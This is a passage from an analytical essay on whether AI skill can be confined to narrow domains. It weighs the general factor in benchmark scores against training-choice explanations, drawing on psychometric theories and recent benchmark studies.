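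Alexander goes further when he compares species and AI models. He cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel for the view that animals' abilities depend largely on how many neurons they have, apart from specialised instincts such as birds' navigation. He links this to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the Bitter Lesson, that AI systems improve more from additional computing power and data than from attempts to program human expertise into them. OpenAI trained larger and larger networks on more and more text, with little help from linguists, and each generation improved at a wide variety of tasks. Alexander expects a large enough network with enough data to exceed humans in many ways, though perhaps not in all.

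This is good evidence that developers can produce broad skill with a simple method, but weaker evidence that the skill has to be broad. The Bitter Lesson advises letting a system learn instead of programming it by hand. A developer can follow that advice while choosing all the data from a single domain, as the makers of strong Go programs have done.

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that an AI model combines several distinct functions, so the concept of intelligence has to be broken up before it can be applied to such a model. The same page includes a suggestion that the closest thing to *g* in AI systems is the amount of computation behind them. If that is right, good models share a resource that helps with every task but can also be devoted entirely to one.

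### A threshold of generality

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defends the much stronger claim that a mind either has generality or lacks it, and that nearly all humans have it. He compares generality to Turing completeness, the ability of a computer to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine needs only a few simple operations to be Turing complete.

Ruthenis's main evidence is that people seem able to understand anything they encounter, at least with effort. They can work out why any animal behaves as it does, and nobody has found a natural process that human concepts can't represent. If minds were just collections of special abilities, he would expect the world to be full of such processes. Octopuses, for instance, might carry out successful plans that no human could follow.

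A system below the threshold can be very strong in a few domains and still have no way of extending its skill on its own. Once a system is above the threshold, it can invent the concepts it needs for a new field, so confinement will eventually fail. Ruthenis also thinks that a weak general system and a very capable non-general one could look alike from the outside. If so, we could not tell from benchmark scores whether a model is above the threshold, and the correlations between those scores would not support either side of the dispute.

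His critics have replied that the comparison with computers weakens his argument. The threshold for Turing completeness is so low that some systems with only a handful of rules meet it. If generality is similar, AI systems may have crossed its threshold decades ago without any sudden gain in power. Critics also point out that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, and that AI systems then acquired them without any obvious core. Language is now a less convincing example, because the models that mastered it also write code and do mathematics.

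The octopus argument has a further problem. People who lacked the concepts for some process might not notice that anything was missing, and might attribute what they saw to chance. So not having noticed such processes is only modest evidence that none exist.

Most people who doubt that AI skill can be confined to narrow domains don't need to assume a threshold at which an AI becomes general. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that generality "isn't all-or-nothing". They consider humans immensely more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, but not universal, since people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs do.

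### A factor and an ability are different things

Someone could accept all of this and still object that it is unrelated to the general factor in AI benchmarks. A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, while a domain-general ability concerns what a single system can learn or do, so either can exist without the other.

Suppose a thousand copies of a system that can learn any subject equally well each study a few subjects chosen at random, then take the same battery of tests. Their scores will differ only because of what they studied, so there will be no positive manifold, even though every copy has as much domain-general ability as possible. If each copy has time for only a few subjects, the correlations between tests will even tend to be slightly negative, because studying one subject leaves less time for the others.

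The objection is correct, and *General intelligence* makes much the same distinction. The objection refutes the simple version of the argument, which treats the general factor and the common ability as the same thing. The correlations might still be evidence for such an ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on how surprising they would be without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a positive manifold has a 95% chance of appearing if one ability drives the scores, and an 80% chance if it doesn't, because developers improve everything together. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of a common ability from 50% to about 54%.

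Yudkowsky and Soares also doubted whether the models had much of the relevant ability. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also in the supplement, they called it a reasonable guess that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. It could recite from more textbooks, but it might have memorised vast numbers of shallow patterns where a child uses deeper ones. They left open whether larger models of the same kind would acquire the "spark" that separates humans from chimpanzees, or whether that would take at least one new invention.

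Models have improved considerably since they wrote that, but most models in the published factor analyses date from 2025 or earlier. If those models lacked the spark, their scores must correlate for some other reason, such as the amount of text and computation that went into each model. Someone who shares this guess should therefore be especially reluctant to cite the general factor as evidence for domain-general ability.

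### Are humans general at all?

The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that humans are a good example of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject this assumption in their position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

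The main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People call him brilliant at chess because they compare him with other people. Ordinary computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard, so by any objective standard humans are bad at chess. Walking feels easy because humans evolved to do it over a very long time, but engineers have found it hard to reproduce. Some animals can do things humans do poorly or not at all, such as navigating by echoes.

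Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied by accusing them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. On this account, human brains are not universal, but they are general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, it is irrelevant, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

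Both sides can be right about this without affecting the argument from chimpanzees, which needs only the claim that humans can learn many more of the domains that matter than chimpanzees can. A list of things humans can't learn does not change that. *General intelligence* anticipates the objection with an example from cryptography. Someone can scramble a long random string with a secure one-way function and write a tiny program that stores the original. That program can then recover the string, which no other mind in the universe can do, but this does not show that the range of human learning is unremarkable.

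The paper's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem has a similar weakness. The theorem states that no learning method beats the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. For example, among all possible sequences of three coin tosses, each pair of first tosses is followed by heads once and by tails once, so no rule for predicting the third toss can be right more than half the time. But the problems that people want AI to solve come from one world, with stable physical laws and recurring patterns, and a method that exploits those patterns can do well on many of them. The theorem rules out an ability that covers every conceivable problem, but running a research programme or a war does not require one.

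Goldfeder and colleagues expect that, because resources are limited, an AI system that devotes its whole capacity to one task should outperform a system of equal size that also has to cover unrelated tasks. Similarly, animals that do well in one environment often do worse elsewhere, and companies that spread themselves too thinly lose to more focused competitors. If so, developers will sometimes have a commercial reason to build specialists, whether or not they care about confinement. But the specialist's advantage shrinks when tasks share many subproblems, because practising one task also helps with the others.

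The AI that the paper recommends would not be confined to one domain anyway. It could learn to outperform humans at anything important that they do, and Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. They suggest that developers give it broad background knowledge and an internal model of the world, partly so that it can carry out tasks it has never practised. Such a system might specialise in one domain for a time, but it could soon switch to another.

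## The reply that training choices produce the correlation

People who doubt that steering skill has to be broad can accept that current AI models are broad, but reply that developers made them so. Companies train the same models on law, mathematics, programming and conversation, and a company that does this well will probably end up with a model that scores well on all four. On this view, the correlations between test scores reflect current industry practice and would weaken if developers trained differently.

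### Buying every skill at once

A developer with more money can buy more of everything that goes into a model, including computing power, text, exercises written by experts, and staff who find and fix weaknesses. Suppose a rich company hires lawyers to write legal exercises and mathematicians to write proofs, while a poorer rival can afford few of either. The rich company's model will probably be better at both subjects, even if learning law doesn't help it learn mathematics.

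A small calculation shows how strong the resulting correlation can be. Let a model's score on each skill be the sum of two parts, both measured from the average:

score on a skill = developer's resources + part specific to that skill

Resources have a variance of 4 across developers. Each specific part has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to resources and to the other specific parts. The variances of unrelated parts add up, so each score has a variance of 5. Any two scores share only resources, so their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8, for every pair of skills.

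With three skills, the correlation matrix is the same as in the earlier example of a first principal component, so a single component accounts for 87% of the variance even though the developers trained each skill separately.

If we replace the developer's resources with a common ability that also has a variance of 4, the matrix stays the same, so factor analysis can't separate the two accounts. Both accounts also lead to the same predictions about an unfamiliar model. If the model scores 5 points above average on one skill, the best guess for any other skill is 4 points above average.

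The accounts lead to different predictions only when someone trains one skill alone. Suppose a developer trains a model on nothing but law and raises its legal score by 5 points. Its mathematics score stays the same if the skills are separate, but also rises by 5 points if the training worked by raising a common ability.

If training in law failed to improve mathematics, someone who believes in a common ability could still say that the training had improved only the part specific to law. The blogger Dalliard makes a similar argument about people in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), a defence of the general factor. He cites a review of memory training that found short-term gains in the abilities people practised and none in less related ones, and considers this consistent with a general ability that training doesn't change. This disagreement hardly matters for confinement, because if a developer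 can reach very high skill in law while mathematics stays low, the skill is confined whether or not a common ability exists.

The example simplifies how developers spend their money. Much of a budget goes to one large training run on a mixture of text, so developers don't pay for most skills separately. But they choose the mixture, and the argument still holds if each part of it mainly teaches its own subject.

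### Shared text, shared targets and missing specialists

Developers also draw on much the same stock of web pages, books and computer code, which keeps the proportions of different subjects roughly constant across models. If 2% of the stock is about law and 1% is about chemistry, a developer who uses ten trillion words instead of one trillion gives its model ten times as much text on both. Models therefore differ much more in the total amount of their training text than in its mix of subjects. This difference in amount can make their scores correlate across subjects, which similarity between models would not do by itself.

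Competition over benchmarks has a similar effect. Developers publish their scores on a familiar list of tests, so a team with a weak result has a reason to collect more training data for that subject. Some teams have the resources to do this for the whole list and others don't, so models from the more thorough teams will tend to score higher on every test. If every team did this equally well, all the scores would rise, but the correlations need not change.

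The correlations also depend on which systems researchers compare. Benchmark studies of language models leave out chess engines and programs that only recognise images, because these can't answer written questions. Almost every model in the samples was built to be general.

Leaving out specialists can create a large correlation. In the example above, two skills each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. Suppose one system in five is instead a specialist that scores 4 points above average on one skill and 4 below on the other, with equal numbers of specialists in each skill. The variance of each skill becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2, and the covariance becomes 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. The correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, although none of the general models has changed.

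Human testing has a milder version of this problem. Shalizi writes in *g, a Statistical Myth* that positive correlations appear especially when researchers exclude people with specialised training in what a test measures. Few people are as narrowly skilled as a chess engine, so excluding specialists matters much more for AI.

In the earlier illustration, a positive manifold had a 95% chance of appearing if one ability drives the scores and an 80% chance if it doesn't. With four processes all pushing scores in the same direction, 80% looks too low. If the chance is 90% instead, someone who began with even odds would end up about 51% confident that one ability drives the scores, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) is about 0.51, rather than 54%. To reach 90% confidence, they would need the manifold to have only about an 11% chance of appearing under the training-choice explanation.

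Repeating the studies does little to help, because they sample models trained on similar text by many of the same companies. Whatever produced the correlations in one study probably produced them in the others. If ten studies were independent, the same two probabilities would bring the total to about 63%.

### Thomson's overlapping abilities

Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity for more than a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice experiments to show that many overlapping causes could produce the pattern that Spearman attributed to one general factor. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts the dispute from Spearman's side.

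In the later version of Thomson's theory, the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds. A bond might be a fact, a habit of thought or something inherited. Each test draws on a random sample of bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally important bonds, and one test uses 64 of them and another uses 49. On average, the two tests will share 0.64 × 49, or about 31 bonds. Dividing this by √(64 × 49), which is 56, gives a correlation of 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the two tests would give the same correlation, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

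Shalizi simulated a larger version. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and had each of 11 tests add up a few hundred of them. Five hundred of the abilities could appear in more than one test, but only three appeared in all 11. A single factor still accounted for 47.8% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. Across a thousand repetitions with new random samples, the factor's average share was 29%.

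Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Any bond can contribute to any test, so Tredoux considers each bond a small piece of general ability. He also thinks the theory leaves out how a mind organises a problem with many dependent steps, because adding more bonds doesn't explain how the right ones work together in the right order.

The first of these objections is partly about wording, but a developer who could build thousands of independent pieces one at a time would have choices that one who could only raise a single ability would lack. Even so, Thomson's theory helps confinement less than it may seem to. In the example with 100 bonds, a developer who has built the 64 needed for the first test already has about 31 of the 49 needed for the second, or almost two-thirds of the second skill, without any common ability.

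Other critics have questioned whether the theory fits the evidence about people. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards should use many of the same bonds, yet the two tasks correlate only modestly. Some very narrow tests also have high loadings on the general factor. Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave intact another that correlates strongly with it across the population, whereas the loss of shared bonds should harm both.

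### Skills that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed an explanation that avoids some of these difficulties. They compared the mind to a lake. If lakes with clearer water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of fish, the reason may be that each part of the lake helps the others thrive, and a biologist need not look for a single quality of "lake fitness".

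In their model, called mutualism, skills start out unrelated and help one another to develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. The growth of skill *i* is

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the current level of the skill, *aᵢ* controls how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach without help. *Mᵢⱼ* is the amount of help it gets from skill *j*, and the sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when each skill equals its own limit plus the help it receives:

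*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. When the limits on the skills were unrelated and the skills didn't help one another, the correlations between skills were close to 0. When the limits correlated at 0.5, much as they would if they all depended on one resource, so did the skills. When the limits were unrelated but every skill helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations between skills were again about 0.5, and a single factor again fitted the data.

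Suppose there are only two skills, with unrelated limits, and each helps the other with strength *m*. Solving the equations gives a correlation of 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). If *m* is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, the same as in the example of developers' resources. Thomson's theory also gives 0.8 if each test uses 80% of the bonds. The table shows what each account predicts if training raises the first skill by 2 points.

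| Source of the 0.8 correlation | Rise in the second skill |
|---|---|
| Separate skills and a shared budget | 0 |
| Two skills that help each other | 1 |
| Overlapping bonds, with training improving all those the first skill uses equally | 1.6 |
| One common ability, which the training raises | 2 |

Three of the four accounts explain the correlation without a common ability, but the second skill stays at its original level in only one of them. So showing that nothing in a model corresponds to the general factor would not establish that its skills can be kept apart.

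Under mutualism, skills can also correlate strongly even when improving one does little for the others. In the simulation with 16 skills, the correlations were about 0.5, but the equations imply that raising one skill would raise each of the others by only a sixth as much. Van der Maas and colleagues say similarly that people's speed of thought and working memory correlate highly with the general factor, but training either may do little for intelligence as a whole.

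A developer also can't tell from the loadings which skill they would need to withhold. In two further simulations, a skill had a high loading either because it strongly influenced the others or because they strongly influenced it. Withholding the skill would hold back the others in the first case but have little effect on them in the second.

The model is also consistent with brain damage that impairs one ability but spares others. One ability may help another develop without remaining part of it, so damage to the first need not harm the second. If something similar is true of AI models, leaving a subject out of training could weaken other skills that would have grown with its help, while removing it after training might not.

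### Shared bottlenecks

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue that tests correlate because they require the same few executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions, and suppressing an obvious but wrong answer. A vocabulary test also requires verbal ability, and a mental rotation test requires spatial ability, but someone who loses track of the task will fail either one.

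Strength in one kind of process therefore can't make up for weakness in another, so under the theory the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Suppose a person meets executive demands 50% of the time, verbal demands 90% and spatial demands 60%. The chance of a right answer is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% on a verbal question and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% on a spatial one. Perfecting the verbal ability raises only the chance on verbal questions, to 50%. Raising the chance of meeting executive demands to 90% raises both, to 81% and 54%.

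This theory doesn't treat the general factor as an ability either. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) attribute the factor to several executive processes and many specialised ones, which different tests draw on in overlapping combinations. Kovacs and Conway conclude that a single general ability would be enough to explain the correlations but isn't needed.

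Process overlap is the least encouraging of the psychological theories for anyone who hopes to confine steering skill. Keeping a goal in mind and resisting distractions are useful in almost any long task, so a system that acquired these abilities while learning to manage a warehouse could use them elsewhere. It would still lack the specialised knowledge of other domains, but how much protection that gave would depend on how hard the knowledge was to acquire.

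### Shalizi's critique and the published answer

Shalizi uses Thomson's model to attack the inference from correlations to a general ability, not as a serious account of thought. He says the model produces too neat a general factor, because real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulated data passed. A general ability may exist, but the correlations can't establish it, just as a watch that stopped at 12 is no evidence that it's 12 o'clock, even if it is.

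He also suspects that the correlations in people come partly from how psychologists choose their tests. If they accept a new intelligence test only when it agrees with the old ones, a general factor is bound to appear.

Dalliard's answer to this second point is strong. Several psychologists set out to measure separate abilities and found a general factor anyway. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test regarded the factor as a statistical artefact, yet the correlations among the test's 29 parts were all positive, from 0.046 to 0.728. In a study of twins and their families, people took 42 tests from three sets, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive.

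*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* also argues that sampling and mutualism can't refute the general factor, because they are explanations of it. Height is the sum of many bone lengths, but it is still a real measurement on which people differ. Dalliard adds that the general factor predicts results at school and work better than narrower abilities do, and that it is related to features of the brain. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *g, a Statistical Myth* thought this answer was uncharitable, given Shalizi's disclaimer about Thomson's model. But the reader also wanted Shalizi to offer a credible alternative to a general ability.

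Dalliard and Shalizi are answering different questions. Dalliard gives good reasons to think that the general factor is a useful measurement of people, and Shalizi is right that a useful measurement need not correspond to a single cause. This matters for confinement because traits that are correlated can sometimes be changed separately. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, but a surgeon who lengthened someone's legs would not lengthen their arms.

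Dalliard's best evidence also applies less directly to AI. The psychologists who failed to find independent abilities could choose the tests but not how the test-takers had grown up, whereas AI developers decide what goes into a model. Comparable evidence would be that repeated, serious attempts to build models with separate skills had all produced broad models. Benchmark studies don't provide that, because hardly any of the models they compare come from such attempts.

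### Narrowness as a design choice

If an AI can have some skills without others, a developer could build narrow systems and still offer people a wide range of help. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which general intelligence would be a property of a large collection of services, including translation, engineering design and the development of new services. No single agent would need to have all of these skills or pursue its own goals across these fields.

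Drexler distinguishes the capacity to learn from competence at a particular task. In people the two usually go together, because the person who learned a job is the one who does it. In AI, one system can develop another, and the finished system need not keep learning. He argues that broad capability is best built by combining well-focused systems, and that a single general agent would offer no compelling advantage over them.

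Drexler's idea of focus differs from confinement. He thinks a translation system can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate. Such a system would have a narrow job, but it might have much of what other jobs require. The collection of services would not be confined either, because it would include a service for developing any missing skill. Drexler accepts that the collection could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

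The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related case for what he calls Tool AI in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at the same time. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage, and he gives AlphaGo as an example of one that is capable but narrow. Developers could also combine components that people can monitor, so that the whole is general and capable but no single part comes close to being both.

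Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems, including ones that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already much narrower than chatbots. He thinks physicists need better tools more than they need an artificial physicist. He accepts that some benefits, such as cures for diseases, would take longer. He also concedes that narrowness may cause systems to fail on unusual cases, but says many designs lie between completely narrow and fully general.

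These proposals show that building narrow systems is a coherent aim and that some already work well. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work such as running a company, which, unlike recognising speech, draws on many domains at once.

The LessWrong reply to Alexander supports the case for narrowness by comparing AI systems with people. Nearly everyone has working vision, memory, language and control of movement, so tests of people rarely show what happens when one is missing. An AI system can lack any of them. The reply suggests that GPT-4 would probably have done very well on a written test about football and scored zero on a test of playing it, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. It also cites an agent that could mine diamonds in Minecraft but couldn't build a house because its vision was so poor.

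Those examples date from 2023, and developers have since given general models better vision, longer memory and more ways to use software. This fits the view that skills come from what developers choose to add, but it also shows that they have been choosing to add skills to general models.

### Demand for general models

Customers have good reasons to prefer general models. An office assistant that reads contracts but can't check the sums in them is less useful than one that does both, and few companies know in advance every task they will want help with. Aguirre acknowledges that much of the excitement about modern AI is due to its generality.

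General models can also be cheaper for a company that serves many markets. Suppose a general model costs 40 units to train, a specialist costs 1, and the company serves 100 markets, each needing a different kind of work. Training a specialist for each would cost 100 units, so the general model is cheaper even if learning one kind of work doesn't help at all with another. A company that served only one market would choose a specialist, but that model would probably never appear in a study of general benchmarks.

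The correlation between test scores could therefore stay strong for decades even if nothing about cognition required it. Its persistence would then be poor evidence for a common ability, just as a shortage of powerful specialist systems on the market would be poor evidence that nobody could build them.

This reply offers limited reassurance to anyone who wants confined systems, because if developers could build them but had little commercial reason to, someone would have to pay for them or require them by law. Aguirre expects limits on AI model size to lead companies to put more effort into smaller, more specialised systems. But a smaller model can still be general, and customers would still have the same reasons to want a general model.

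## Which explanation fits the benchmark data better

A common ability and a shared budget can produce the same table of correlations, so the strength of the general factor doesn't show which is responsible. Other features of the scores may help distinguish them. For example, if the correlations come from developers' choices, they should weaken when developers start training their models in different ways, and each developer's priorities should show up in the variation that the general factor doesn't explain.

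### General capability and "Claudiness"

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each one, which they do because customers want models with many skills. These are extreme forms of the common-ability and training-choice explanations, and they leave out intermediate possibilities, such as separate skills that partly help one another.

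AlphaGo fits the contingent world, while language models trained only to predict the next piece of web text fit the deep one, because they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the 12 benchmarks that mattered most, so the component was close to a plain average of the scores.

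The next component was barely larger than parallel analysis would predict for random numbers. Models that did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, scored high on it, and models that did well at vision and very hard mathematics scored low. Burnham couldn't explain this pattern until a colleague looked at the list of models and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

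Principal components must be unrelated to one another, so when the first has only positive weights, every later one must have some negative weights. The negative weights on vision and mathematics therefore mean that Claude models did worse in these areas than their general level would suggest, though they may still be good at both.

Burnham counts this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. It had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional in that area. If work on coding had raised one common ability, the models should have improved at mathematics too.

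The evidence is slight, because a component of borderline size may be due to chance. The five Claude models are also successive products of one company, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Estimating missing scores from similar models may have made the models look more alike than they are. A common ability is also compatible with a company adding some specific skill on top of it.

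*Starburst*'s makers noticed a similar gap on their independent reasoning benchmark. Anthropic's models stayed below a threshold for most of 2025 while other leading companies' models kept overtaking one another. Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold in November. This is an informal observation about one benchmark, but it fits Burnham's account of a company that was behind on a kind of task it had not prioritized.

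The number of components an analyst finds also depends on the data analyzed. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses rating questions on 18 ability scales, objects that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a different approach and split broad abilities such as language understanding into finer ones, including comprehension of long documents. So the small size of the "Claudiness" component doesn't show that models differ in only one or two ways.

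Burnham thinks developers' spending may be stronger evidence than this component. Companies invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where models practise a particular industry's tasks. In a purely deep world, buying separate data for each industry would make little sense. But developers might also buy it because practice in one industry improves performance in others, so the spending doesn't show how much skill transfers between industries.

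### Removing the effect of release date

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from comparing older models with newer ones. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

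On these 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the amount by which each model was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. With the effect of release date removed, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. Parallel analysis retained only that component.

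Krakauer compares the average correlation after this correction, 0.71, with 0.82 before it, but the 0.82 appears to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component that explains 90% of the variance on five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the fall on the same tests was probably from 0.87 to 0.71. The paper also reports 28 benchmark pairs both for a set of six benchmarks and for a set of eight, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs.

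The 77% shows that general progress over time is not the only source of the factor. It doesn't favour a common ability over a shared budget, because companies differ in resources at any given date, and one company often releases a large and a small model together. The correction for date is also imperfect. It removes part of the common ability if newer models are better because that ability has grown, and it leaves in some of the effect of date if progress did not follow a straight line.

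Krakauer's other main result is about change over time. He grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
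| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall from 92% to companies specialising. In 2023, he says, they all followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data. Then some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others tuned them for code or gave them tools. If he is right, the result favours the training-choice explanation, since the earlier correlation was probably stronger because developers used similar methods.

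But the groups are too small to show that the fall from 0.90 to 0.73 is real. If the true correlation between two benchmarks were 0.85 throughout, only about two-thirds of samples of seven models would give a figure between 0.64 and 0.94, and both observed figures are well within that range. Averaging over six pairs of benchmarks reduces this error less than averaging over six independent samples would, because every pair uses the same models.

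Rising scores could also have lowered the correlations without any specialisation. On the five-benchmark set, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, which left the better models less room to differ. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with variance 9 and a test-specific part with variance 1. Any two tests then correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. If the variance of the general part falls to 2.7 because the models are closer together, the correlation falls to 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. Spearman noticed the same effect in university students.

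The last group's four models are too few to establish a second factor. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88, or about 1.4 on the usual scale, where the eigenvalues of four tests add up to 4. A common rule of thumb is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1. But four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so at most three eigenvalues are nonzero, and these must average at least 4/3 even if the scores are random. A second eigenvalue above 1 would therefore be unsurprising. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models, and calls the second factor suggestive.

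When he instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He says the fall is small because the older models remain in the calculation and hide changes among the newer ones. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the "fall of G" in his title comes mostly from the small separate groups.

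Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that skills at different kinds of task partly trade off against each other, but the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. When the first component weights five tests almost equally, each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. This alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

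The exceptions were GSM8K and HumanEval, which remained positively correlated at 0.53, and MATH and GPQA Diamond, at 0.59. Krakauer calls these pairs "execution" and "reasoning". The first combines arithmetic with programming and the second combines mathematics with science, so neither looks like a skill in one subject that a developer could add or leave out. The pairs may instead reflect difficulty, since the first is much easier than the second.

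One correlation in the paper, between scores on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), was only 0.04. Krakauer takes this to mean that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But only recent models have been tested on MMLU-Pro, and most of them do well on HumanEval, so their scores may have varied too little to show a correlation. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison.

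### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers can prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the test itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. For example, a developer might include thousands of multiple-choice questions in the training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. This is legitimate, unlike leaking the test questions, but it makes models hard to compare.

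The researchers tested 56 base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet adapted into assistants. For the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, mainly because the older models improved so much.

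Another experiment showed that part of what the newer models had learned was how to answer multiple-choice questions. The benchmarks ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are normally scored by which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on either. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on one and 11 on the other. Extra training on multiple-choice questions from other sources removed most of both gaps.

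A developer who includes multiple-choice practice in training can raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once, even if the model's knowledge of their subjects hasn't changed. If only some developers do this, scores on those benchmarks become more correlated across models, as the training-choice explanation predicts.

Many of the older models had scored no better than chance on MMLU, yet they improved after extra training that took very little computing power compared with their original training. This matters for confinement because a broadly trained model can score as if it lacks a skill when it is close to having it.

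In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that giving models equal preparation strengthened the general factor. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each model for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. If uneven preparation were the main source of the general factor, equal preparation should have weakened it.

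The benchmarks' rankings also became more similar. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

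Agreement between subjects was also nearly as high as agreement within them. Agreement among question-answering benchmarks was 0.83, and their agreement with tests of common sense was 0.81. Mathematics was the clearest exception, with agreement of 0.84 between its two benchmarks but only 0.66 to 0.77 with other subjects. By the standard Kearns applied to Epoch's data, it was the strongest candidate for a separate ability.

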